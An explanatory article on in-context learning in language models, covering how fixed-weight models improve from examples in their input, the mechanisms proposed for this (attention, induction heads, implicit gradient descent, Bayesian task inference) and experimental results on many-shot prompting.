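# Learning new skills in context: how far a language model can improve without changing its weights

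## What it means to learn without changing the weights

In-context learning happens when a language model gets better at a task because of something in its input, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. For example, a user might paste thirty solved puzzles into a chat, and the model then solves a thirty-first that it would otherwise have got wrong. In a new chat without the puzzles, the improvement is gone. The term became common after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) used it to describe GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could take on many tasks after a handful of examples and no further training.

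A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model's context is everything it can read at that moment, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and its own earlier output. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples of a typical task. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test from Tencent and Fudan University, includes problems with inputs of up to 65,000 tokens, about the length of a short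 novel.

Training sets the weights. In pre-training, a developer runs the network over an enormous body of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Post-training refines the result and includes fine-tuning, or further training on a more specific body of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a general model that a developer trains further on radiological images. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. All of these methods change the weights, but ordinary use after release does not.

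Language models are now often used for more than single answers. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, by running commands, searching the web or editing files. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out each action and adds the result to the context. An agent that works for a day therefore builds up a long record of what it tried and what happened, which the network processes like any other input.

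### One function, two ways to change it

All of this fits into one expression, p(y | x, C; θ). It stands for the probability that the model produces the output y, where x is the task at hand, C is the rest of the context and θ (theta) is the full set of weights. Because the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(y | x, C; θ) = p(y₁ | x, C; θ) × p(y₂ | x, C, y₁; θ) × …

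Each token that the model has written thus becomes part of the input for the next one.

Training changes the weights θ. The simplest training step is θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error on the training examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. From then on, the model computes p(y | x, C; θ′) for every user and every task, including tasks unrelated to the examples. In-context learning keeps θ fixed and replaces the context C with a richer context C′. The model then computes p(y | x, C′; θ), but only while C′ stays in the window.

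The change to C can be simple. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), it is a short text file of skills, written in ordinary language, that the software places in front of the material before the model answers. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) call the two routes in-weight and in-context learning. They argue that long-running agents will need both, because frequent changes to the weights tend to erase older knowledge and ever-longer contexts become slow and unreliable.

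### Recall, look-up and acquisition

A model can score better with C′ than with C without having learned a skill. Suppose the context holds the rulebook of an invented card game, and the model does better with it than without it. If the game resembles rummy, a few lines of the rulebook could be enough for the model to recall rummy tactics from training. Or the test may have asked how many cards each player draws, and the model looked up the number in the rulebook. The model has acquired a skill only if it can choose good moves in positions that the rulebook never describes, in a game whose tactics it did not already know from training.

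When they introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues could not tell whether the model learned tasks "from scratch" or recognised tasks it had seen in training. They thought the answer probably varied in degree from task to task. Translation clearly had to be learned in pre-training, but unscrambling words and using nonsense words after a definition seemed more likely to be learned from scratch.

For classification tasks, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found a way to pull recall and new learning apart. They took 16 datasets, for instance reviews to sort by sentiment, and showed models from three families a number of labelled examples under three conditions. In the first the labels were right. In the second they drew the labels at random, so that the examples still revealed what sort of task it was but no longer which answer belonged to which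 input. A model that only recognises the task should not mind, because for such a model

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}; θ) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}; θ),

which means that a heap of inputs and a separate heap of labels serve it as well as the pairs do. In the third condition they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, assigned afresh for each prompt. Here only the pairs could tell the model what to answer.

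With random labels, even a GPT-3 model of 350 million weights scored about 10 points above the baseline after eight examples, but larger models and more examples brought almost no further improvement. With arbitrary labels, the small models did poorly, while the large ones kept improving with more examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the largest of Meta's OPT models scored as well as they did with the correct labels. These models are old, and the experiment now matters mostly for its design. Pan and colleagues concede that mapping a new pattern onto old concepts could still count as an advanced form of recognition. A model that learns to write "3" for a favourable review has learned a new pairing, but it already knew what a favourable review was.

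*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) puts recall and acquisition into a single calculation, worked out for simple linear functions. Pre-training gives the model a prior probability for each skill, and the examples in the context then shift those probabilities:

p(skill | C) ∝ p(C | skill) × p(skill).

When the examples closely fit a common skill, a few are enough to identify it. A rare skill needs more. A skill with a prior probability of zero stays at zero no matter how many examples the model sees. If real models work anything like this, being reminded of a skill and learning one differ only in degree, and nothing a model learns in context is entirely new.

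### Four checks for acquisition

A difference of degree can still be a large one, and experiments can narrow it down. A claim that a model acquired a skill in context is credible to the extent that:

1. the material was absent from training;
2. the score rises as the context gains relevant material;
3. the rise disappears when the experimenter corrupts the content;
4. the skill works on unseen cases.

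The first check is meant to rule out recall, and ordinary test questions often fail it. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that examples in a prompt tend to bring memorised training data to the surface, and that examples without labels produced most of this effect. When examples improved performance over a prompt with none, the scores correlated very strongly with the amount of surfaced memory. This is only a correlation, and memory cannot explain everything. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested models on patterns of randomly drawn tokens, which are very unlikely to occur in any training text. Models of the open Pythia family could still detect and continue these patterns, but they did worse when the tokens were rarer. A program that simply copied symbols would do equally well with common and rare ones, so the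 models' ability went beyond memory but still depended on the statistics of the training text.

The experts who wrote the problems for Dou and colleagues used three kinds of material from outside a model's training. They invented some, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered existing material, for example by changing a mathematical definition, and collected niche or very recent documents. The niche documents will probably stop being new to models first, since a manual that was new in 2026 may be in the training data of the next model. When Dou and colleagues withheld the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. This shows that the model lacked the facts, but not that it lacked the skill. A model that already reasons well about law may need only the fictional statutes, in which case it had most of the skill beforehand.

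The second check is how the model's score changes as material is added to the context. If the material only reminds the model of a skill it already has, it helps early or not at all, which is why the scores with random labels stayed flat for Pan and colleagues. If the model is looking up an answer, its score jumps when the right passage enters the context. If it is learning a new skill, its score should keep rising with more material. Brown and colleagues saw this when they had GPT-3 remove stray symbols from words. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and more steeply in larger models. A flat score is weaker evidence than a rising one, though, because one clearly stated rule might teach the model everything there is to learn in a single step.

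The third check is to corrupt the content of the material while keeping its form. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that shuffling the labels in a statistical classification task lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 49.6%, which is chance. By contrast, the small models tested by Pan and colleagues performed almost the same with eight examples whether the labels were right or wrong. Corruption is a good test for recall, but it can't distinguish learning from look-up, because a model that only looks up answers in a rulebook will also answer wrongly if the rulebook contains a wrong number.

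It is hard to decide how different from the examples a case must be to count as unseen. Another puzzle of the same type is a mild test, while one that uses the same principle in an unfamiliar form is much harder. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning satisfies the mathematical definition of learning, but finds it rather narrow in practice. After accounting for memorisation, pre-training and the wording of prompts, de Wynter found that models picked up regularities in the prompt itself, which left them sensitive to shifts in the distribution of inputs. This sensitivity was greatest with prompting styles such as chain-of-thought, where the model writes out intermediate steps. Accuracy also differed between formally similar tasks, which should not happen if the model has learned what the tasks have in common.

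### Gain and normalised gain

For an agent that works through a series of related tasks, the natural experiment is to run it with and without its history. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, a test from Berkeley and Snorkel AI that is separate from CL-bench despite the similar name, define two kinds of run. In a stateless run the system meets each task afresh and has only the current task x to go on. In a stateful run it also has the history of earlier tasks and their rewards. The gain is the difference between the two scores:

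gain = stateful score − stateless score.

Both scores come from the same system on the same tasks, so whatever makes a task easy or hard for that system enters both and cancels out. What remains is the contribution of experience. A gain of 0.05 means something different to a system near the ceiling than to one near the floor, however, so Asawa and colleagues divide by the room that was left for improvement:

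normalised gain = gain / (maximum score − stateless score).

A system that scores 0.60 with its history and 0.40 without it, where the maximum is 1, has a gain of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The largest possible gain over its stateless score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, so its normalised gain is 0.20 / 0.60, or about 0.33. This means that experience produced a third of the possible improvement. A stronger system that goes from 0.85 to 0.90 has a gain of only 0.05 but the same normalised gain. Both measures are negative when the history makes the system perform worse. The ratio has a precedent in Richard Hake's 1998 survey of some six thousand physics students.

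Gain measures how much the history helped, but not how. In one task from Asawa and colleagues, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with deliberately obscure names, and it scores higher if it uses fewer exploratory queries. Once the agent finds out that the column "vrf" records whether a review is verified, it can reuse that fact in later questions, which raises its gain. This is closer to look-up than to skill, even though the agent discovered the fact itself. To show that the agent had become better at exploring databases, one would have to test it on a different database, as in the fourth check.

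### A model that changes after testing

The distinction matters in practice because developers and outside evaluators test a model around the time of its release, usually without letting it practice the tasks first. Those tests measure p(y | x, C; θ) only for the contexts the testers supply. If a long task can fill C with material from which the model learns skills, the model may gain abilities during the task that tests at release did not find, even though its weights have not changed. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that a system that learns on the job could gain dangerous capabilities after release, which makes them harder to detect beforehand. The models in that test improved little with repetition.

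How much a model can improve depends heavily on what is in its context. Worked examples pair questions with correct answers, and a long context window can hold hundreds or thousands of them. A grammar book explains how a language works, and written rules do the same for an invented game or legal system, but the model has to work out how to apply them. Rewards from earlier attempts carry less information, since a low score marks an answer as bad without supplying a better one. A model that learns by direct practice also has to decide what to try, and if it explores badly, its context will contain little worth learning from.

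## How a fixed network can learn from its input

Training fixes the weights of a language model, but the numbers that pass through the network still change with every input. Almost all language models are transformers, networks that compare the tokens in their context with one another. These comparisons can lead the same weights to produce different answers to the same question after different examples. Researchers understand well how the comparisons work, but they know much less about how a trained model uses them when it reads a set of examples. *Beyond the Black Box*, a January 2026 survey of theories of language models, still lists the mechanism as an open question.

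### Attention

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, the list has 4,096 entries. Suppose the text is "Anna fed the cat because it", and the network is updating its vector for "it". An attention layer makes this update in four steps.

1. It multiplies the vector e of every token by three matrices of weights. The results are a query q = W_Q e, a key k = W_K e and a value v = W_V e. Roughly, the query represents what would be relevant to this token, the key what the token can be matched on, and the value what information it can pass along.
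2. It compares the query of "it" with the key of each token so far by taking their dot product: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score means a good match.
3. It turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, with a function called softmax: shareᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σ exp(score). If "cat" scores 2, "Anna" scores 0 and the rest score far lower, "cat" gets about 88% and "Anna" about 12%.
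4. It adds up the values in proportion to these shares, multiplies the sum by one more matrix and adds the result to the vector for "it", which now contains information about the cat.

A layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small conventional network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token's vector separately. A large model has dozens of these layers stacked in sequence.

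The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are part of the weights θ and stay the same after training, but the network computes the shares afresh from the context. The shares determine how strongly one token influences another, much as a weight determines how strongly one unit influences another.

### Induction heads

One simple use of attention is to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the input. If a story introduces a character named Dravik Ool and "Dravik" turns up again a page later, the next token is probably "Ool", even though no training text contained the name. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) traced this ability to two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the vector for the next token, so the vector for "Ool" records that "Dravik" came before it. The second, called the induction head, forms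 a query at the new "Dravik" that matches this record. It therefore attends to "Ool" and raises the probability that "Ool" comes next. More generally, when the input has the form [A][B] … [A], the pair raises the probability of [B], whatever A and B are.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. Early on, every model with more than one layer abruptly formed induction heads and got much better at using its context. The researchers measured this improvement by how much easier the 500th token was to predict than the 50th. A model with one layer can't form induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads could form at a different point in training, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the in-context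 learning.

They went on to suggest that a looser version of the circuit, which matches tokens that are similar rather than identical, might account for most in-context learning in large models too, but their evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds some causal evidence at moderate sizes. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, and a model of 3 billion did far worse than it did with them. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is strong evidence that these models rely on induction heads to predict sequences, a task well suited to copying, but it doesn't explain how a model answers a question when the context contains no similar case to copy from.

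### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Attention can also do arithmetic on the examples. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that a single layer of linear attention can produce the same prediction as a step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value directly by its score.

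Take two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query 3. The task is to predict the output, assuming a rule of the form y = wx. The right weight is 2, so the right answer is 6. Ordinary gradient descent might start from w = 0 with the error

L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²,

whose gradient is Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 this is (0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2 = −10. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1·(−10) = 1.0, and the prediction for 3 is 1.0 × 3 = 3.0.

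Now let a linear attention head use the inputs 1 and 2 as keys, the outputs 2 and 4 as values, and 3 as the query. Scaled by the same 0.1, its output is

0.1 (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 0.1 (6 + 24) = 3.0.

The two calculations differ only in their order. Gradient descent combines the examples into a weight and then multiplies it by the query. Attention multiplies each example by the query and then adds up the results, so the "learned" weight of 1.0 never appears in the network.

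A second layer can take a second step because the first layer also updates the examples. The first layer subtracts the prediction made with w = 1.0 from each example's output, leaving 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2. The same attention sum over these remainders gives 0.1 (1·1·3 + 2·2·3) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5.

| Attention layers | Equivalent weight | Unexplained outputs | Prediction for 3 |
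|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 and 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

Here every layer halves the remaining error. A network with a fixed number of layers can take only a limited number of steps before it produces its output.

Training may not find the weights that a proof shows to exist, so Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on random regression problems, each with ten input numbers and a new rule. A one-layer model learned nearly the same weights as the hand-built construction, and its errors grew as gradient descent's did when test inputs lay outside the training range. Deeper models beat plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. With MLPs added, the models could fit curves such as sine waves.

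The construction assumes that each token already holds both an input and its output, but in ordinary text these are separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, the first layer learned to copy each output next to its input, much like the first head in Olsson's circuit, and the second layer then performed the gradient step. Models with softmax matched gradient descent less closely. All of these models had trained only on regression problems laid out as examples followed by a query.

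Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this shows only what some transformer could do, not what a model trained on ordinary text does. The construction needs query and key matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and those of LLaMA-7B are far less sparse. It also needs one particular set of weights, but the open model GPT-J kept its in-context ability over a long stretch of training while its weights changed steadily. Language models are also sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order.

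*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) weakens this last argument by pointing out that gradient descent is also sensitive to order when it takes the examples one at a time. But Shen and colleagues also compared the two methods directly on LLaMA-7B, and found that putting examples in the prompt changed the model's output probabilities differently from taking gradient steps on the same examples. They conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis, which still seems right for large models trained on text.

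### The context as a temporary change of weights

There is a looser sense in which context always acts like a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider the point where the output of attention enters the MLP. Suppose, with single numbers for simplicity, that the first MLP weight is 2 and that attention delivers 1 when the query stands alone and 1.5 when examples precede it. The MLP then computes 2 × 1.5 = 3. It would have computed the same 3 without any examples if its weight had been 3 instead of 2. For whole matrices, the smallest change that has this effect is

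ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²,

where A(x) is the output of attention for the query x alone and A(C, x) is its output with the context C. The change has rank one, meaning that it affects how the layer treats a single direction of its input and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. Repeated through all the layers, with matching changes to some added constants, this gives

p(y | x, C; θ) = p(y | x; θ + Δθ(C, x)).

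Dherin and colleagues at Google Research checked the equation on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and its two sides agreed to about one part in a million.

The equation is exact, but it is weak evidence of learning. The hardware never computes Δθ, and the equation also holds for a network with random weights and a meaningless prompt, which nobody would call learning. Dherin and colleagues show how to write the growing change as a series of gradient steps, one per token, but they add that any series of changes can be written this way. Their experiments are better evidence. In the regression model, the implicit change lowered the error about as fast as fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two changes pointed in similar directions.

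Δθ also depends on the query x, so in general no single edit to the weights can reproduce exactly what a context does for every query. But a fixed edit can approximate it. For a one-layer regression model, Dherin and colleagues averaged over up to 100 queries and obtained a fixed change that also worked fairly well for new ones.

### Inference about a known task

The main rival to these accounts holds that the model doesn't build a new rule from the examples at all. It works out which of the tasks it met in training they come from. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents tend to stick to a subject. To predict the next word of a short biography, it helps to recognise that the text is a biography, in which a nationality often follows a name. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma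 Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" contains the same clue. In their account the model weighs all the concepts it knows:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

Bayes' rule gives the last factor, as it did for skills in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*. The rule multiplies each concept's prior probability by the probability of the prompt under that concept, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

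The earlier numbers show how this differs from gradient descent. Suppose a model knows two tasks, "add one", with a prior probability of 0.8, and "double", with 0.2. The example (1, 2) fits both equally well, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged. Allowing for mistakes in the text, suppose the output in the next example, (2, 4), has a probability of 0.9 if the task is doubling and 0.05 if it is adding one. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "double" and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for "add one", so the probability of "double" rises to 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82%. The model's best answer for 3 is now 6, the right answer, whereas one and two gradient steps reached only 3.0 and 4.5.

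Xie and colleagues proved that such a predictor approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows. Their proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt was among those in pre-training and is easy enough to tell from the others. They tested the idea on small transformers trained on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from the training data. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, used a different kind of proof to reach a similar view, that when the training data are a mixture of tasks, learning from examples in the context consists mostly of identifying the task.

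As with gradient descent, the evidence is clearest for small models and artificial data. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that transformers can reproduce exact Bayesian probabilities on problems where the right answer can be calculated. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that Xie's theorem applies to an ideal predictor trained on a specific kind of artificial text, not to arbitrary prompts in natural language.

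The two accounts can also be compatible, because the gradient-descent account describes a procedure and the Bayesian account describes what a good procedure should output. In von Oswald's experiments, the rules came from a bell curve that covers every possible slope, so a Bayesian predictor would also have given some probability to a slope missing from its training data and moved gradually towards the right answer. The accounts conflict only if a model's knowledge is more like a list of separate tasks than a continuous range, and natural language probably has some of both.

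### Recognising a task and learning one

Random labels show how far a model gets by recognition alone. Pan and colleagues followed an earlier experiment in using them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They gave each model 16 examples, then replaced the answers in those examples with random ones. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 5 points, and the average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models still did much better than with no examples.

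The examples helped more by showing what kind of task it was. When Min and colleagues replaced the input texts with unrelated sentences, most models' scores fell by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by another 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels in the usual way. These models, then, used the examples mainly to determine what the texts looked like and which answers were possible, and had learned the connection between text and answer in training.

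Most of the models in that experiment had 13 billion weights or fewer. Pan and colleagues found that the gap between results with correct labels and results with random ones widens as models grow. They also found that learning from arbitrary labels improved less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on easier ones, such as judging sentiment.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a harsher test by reversing the labels in the examples, so that every favourable review was labelled negative. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its high score, and one that followed them would fall below the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while smaller models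 hardly changed their answers. Larger models also did better when the labels were "foo" and "bar".

Size was not the only factor. Even the largest of the original GPT-3 models fell to the level of guessing but not below it. Versions of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions got better when the labels were "foo" and "bar" but did not follow reversed labels. Fine-tuning evidently strengthened the models' reliance on the ordinary meaning of "positive" more than their ability to learn from examples. Nearly all models in use today have been fine-tuned this way, so the earlier results for raw models may not apply to them.

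Later work makes the difference between small and large models less clear. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones, however many examples the context held. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models of about 1.3 billion weights learned reversed labels in tasks that depend on understanding a passage. The two findings are compatible. A model can learn the reversed pairing and still do worse with it because the labels' familiar meanings continue to influence its answers. As with Pan's arbitrary labels, only the pairing of inputs with labels is new.

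Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities depend on different attention heads in large language models. One group of heads moves the model's internal state towards the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". The other turns it towards the correct answer within that set. Disabling heads and altering the inputs affected the two abilities largely independently. This supports the view that models combine stored solutions with rules inferred from the context, in a mixture that depends on their training and on how informative the context is. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) draws the same conclusion from a range of earlier experiments, including some with substitution ciphers.

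### Skills far from the training data

All these accounts predict that examples help with familiar tasks, but their predictions differ when the skill is new. Induction heads can handle tokens and names that no one has written before, but only if the context contains a precedent close enough to copy. A model that relied on them alone would do well on a new case that resembled one of its examples and poorly on one that only followed the same principle.

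If a model does something like gradient descent, it can fit relations that never occurred in training, and it should improve steadily as examples accumulate. But the number of layers limits how much fitting it can do before each token, and it can only combine features that its network already computes. If training never led it to represent the tone of a syllable, for example, a rule about tones would be hard to fit however many examples it saw.

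The Bayesian account, at least in its strict form, is the most pessimistic, because it implies that no number of examples should be enough to teach a skill wholly absent from training. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that how well a model does in context on any task depends on all the tasks in its pre-training. Xie's small transformers did fail on unseen concepts, but they had been trained on only five. A model trained on much of the internet has seen far more tasks, and it is hard to say which skills, if any, have a prior of exactly zero.

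*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gives some support to the pessimists, because it suggests that large models can represent new information more easily than they can use it. The models were given new meanings that existed only in the prompt. Open-weight models often formed an internal representation of the new structure but failed to use it in simple tasks. The best commercial reasoning models of early 2026 could not use such patterns reliably either.

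A model may still be able to learn a new skill if it combines skills the model already has. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might handle an unseen combination of familiar content and familiar operations, such as copying or reordering. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) develops a related idea for long tasks. In its theory, a model can't select a task that had zero probability in pre-training, but it can carry out a plan whose steps are all familiar. Errors build up across steps, and a single unfamiliar step can make the whole plan fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step plan succeeds about 60% of the time.

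Tong and colleagues assume that the plan is given and do not address how a model would find it. If they are right, a description that breaks a new skill into familiar steps could help a model more than many finished examples, because the model would have to work out the steps from the examples itself.

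## Learning from hundreds or thousands of examples

The simplest way to teach a model more in context is to add worked examples. GPT-3's context window had room for about a hundred at most. In 2024, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues used hundreds and sometimes thousands with Google's Gemini 1.5, whose window held a million tokens or more. Their paper, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, made the method widely known. According to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026), the extra examples brought strong gains on many kinds of task, but the longest prompt did not always score best.

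### Reading the examples once

A many-shot prompt is mostly a long list of examples. In a prompt built from Banking-77, a collection of customers' messages to a bank, each entry has a message on one line ("My physical card is not working") and its category on the next ("card not working"). The last entry has a new message but leaves the category blank, and the model fills in the most likely continuation.

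The model has to read the thousands of examples only once, which avoids the delay of rereading them for every new message. Each token attends only to the tokens before it, so the keys and values of the examples stay the same whatever comes after them. The software computes them once, for every layer, and stores them in a cache. When a new message arrives, the model processes only the new tokens and compares their queries with the stored keys. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, the cache for 90,000 tokens takes up 11.1 gigabytes, according to *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025).

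The simple version of this works only if every new message follows the same examples in the same order. Researchers therefore tend to pick one random set of examples and reuse it for every message, as *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) notes. The alternative is retrieval, in which a search program picks the examples most similar to each new message, but the model then usually has to read a new prompt every time.

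### How far accuracy rises

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested the method on open models in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. They used five classification datasets and one summarisation dataset, SAMSum, which contains conversations. TREC and TREC-fine contain questions to sort by the kind of answer they ask for, with 6 and 50 categories respectively. NLU contains requests to a voice assistant (68 categories), Clinic-150 contains a broad mix of customer requests (151 categories), and the fifth classification dataset is Banking-77. Most of the models had about seven billion weights, including versions of Llama-2 whose context windows other groups had extended to 32,000 and 80,000 tokens.

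Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of the 80,000-token Llama-2 by an average of 36.8 points across the five classification datasets, with a largest gain of 50.8 points. The software allowed only valid categories as answers, so the model could not have gained this much just by learning the answer format. Summaries also improved with more examples, up to at least 250.

The choice of examples mattered less when there were many of them. Bertsch and colleagues compared random sets with sets retrieved by BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share. On Banking-77, retrieval was 51.5 points better than random choice with one example in the prompt, but only 4.9 points better with 1,500. This would be expected if the model mainly needs an example similar to the message it is classifying. A single random example has the right category about one time in 77,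 whereas 1,500 examples include about 19 from each category, so at least one is nearly always similar.

Order also mattered less with more examples. Reshuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as reshuffling 10. But sorting 1,169 examples from Clinic-150 by category lowered the accuracy of the 32,000-token Llama-2 by 25.7 points. In a sorted list, most of an example's neighbours share its label. Bertsch and colleagues infer that a model represents an example better when it has just read examples with other labels.

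Accuracy usually levelled off before the context window was full. Bertsch and colleagues define saturation as the smallest number of examples that brings a model to 95% of its best accuracy. Llama-2 with an 80,000-token window reached it at 75 examples on TREC and 1,000 on Clinic-150. They also gave 50 to 3,000 examples from Clinic-150 to two of the strongest models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and both levelled off quickly. In this test the software did not restrict answers to the valid categories, and part of the gain came from the models naming fewer nonexistent categories, because the examples showed them which answers were allowed.

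Adding more examples to the context window never significantly hurt performance in these experiments, but it did in several later ones. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76% to 73% on a set of science questions when the number of examples doubled from 256 to 512. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, even in the larger models. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B kept improving on Banking-77 up to 50 to 70 examples per category, or roughly 4,000 to 5,000 in all. The larger Llama-3.3-70B did better than the 8B model with fewer examples but got worse at the largest number.

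Salim and colleagues used the most material, giving models up to a million tokens for translating into and out of Javanese and Sundanese. Their two models, with seven and eight billion weights, were built for context windows of that length. But the gains levelled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, and translations got worse as the window filled up, sometimes becoming worse than with no examples. Sentences paired with their translations helped most, and ordinary web text in the target language helped least by far. But a set of instructions and answers, also written only in the target language, helped about as much as at least one of the two sets of sentence pairs. These instructions probably worked partly by drawing on what the models had already learned about the languages in training.

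### A similar example or a general rule

A model given a thousand labelled messages could work out a general rule for telling the categories apart and apply it to a new message. Or it could find the few messages most like the new one and use their labels, much as an induction head copies what followed an earlier match. Bertsch and colleagues suspected that the model mostly did the latter, and tested this by changing what the examples could attend to.

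Normally, every example can attend to all the examples before it, so the model could combine them step by step into a rule as it reads. Bertsch and colleagues cut most of these connections by dividing the list into blocks and letting each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks just before it and the first block. They included the first block because models tend to put spare attention on the start of a text and work badly if they can't. The new message could still attend to every example.

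With 500 examples from Banking-77 in blocks of 50, the 80,000-token Llama-2 reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 80.0% under full attention. Some connections between examples were necessary, since accuracy fell to 18.7% when each block could attend only to itself, and in a similar test blocks of fewer than ten examples gave results near zero. But once the blocks were large enough, adding more of them raised accuracy sharply, even though examples in distant blocks had no direct connection. If the model had been working out a rule by comparing all the examples with one another, removing most of the comparisons should have lowered accuracy by much more than 2.5 points. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly because they give the model more relevant examples to retrieve.

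The block test can't rule out that the model forms a simple rule only when the new message arrives. In von Oswald's construction, a single attention layer takes a step of gradient descent by adding up contributions from all the examples at the query, which doesn't require the examples to attend to one another.

Removing examples is a more direct test. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, with examples from Banking-77 and Clinic-150. With only the 10% of examples most similar to each new message, both models did almost as well as with the full set, especially in long prompts. Removing that 10% from the full set lowered accuracy at every prompt length. If the models had learned a general rule from thousands of examples, losing a tenth of them should hardly have lowered accuracy,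 so this is strong evidence for look-up, at least in classification.

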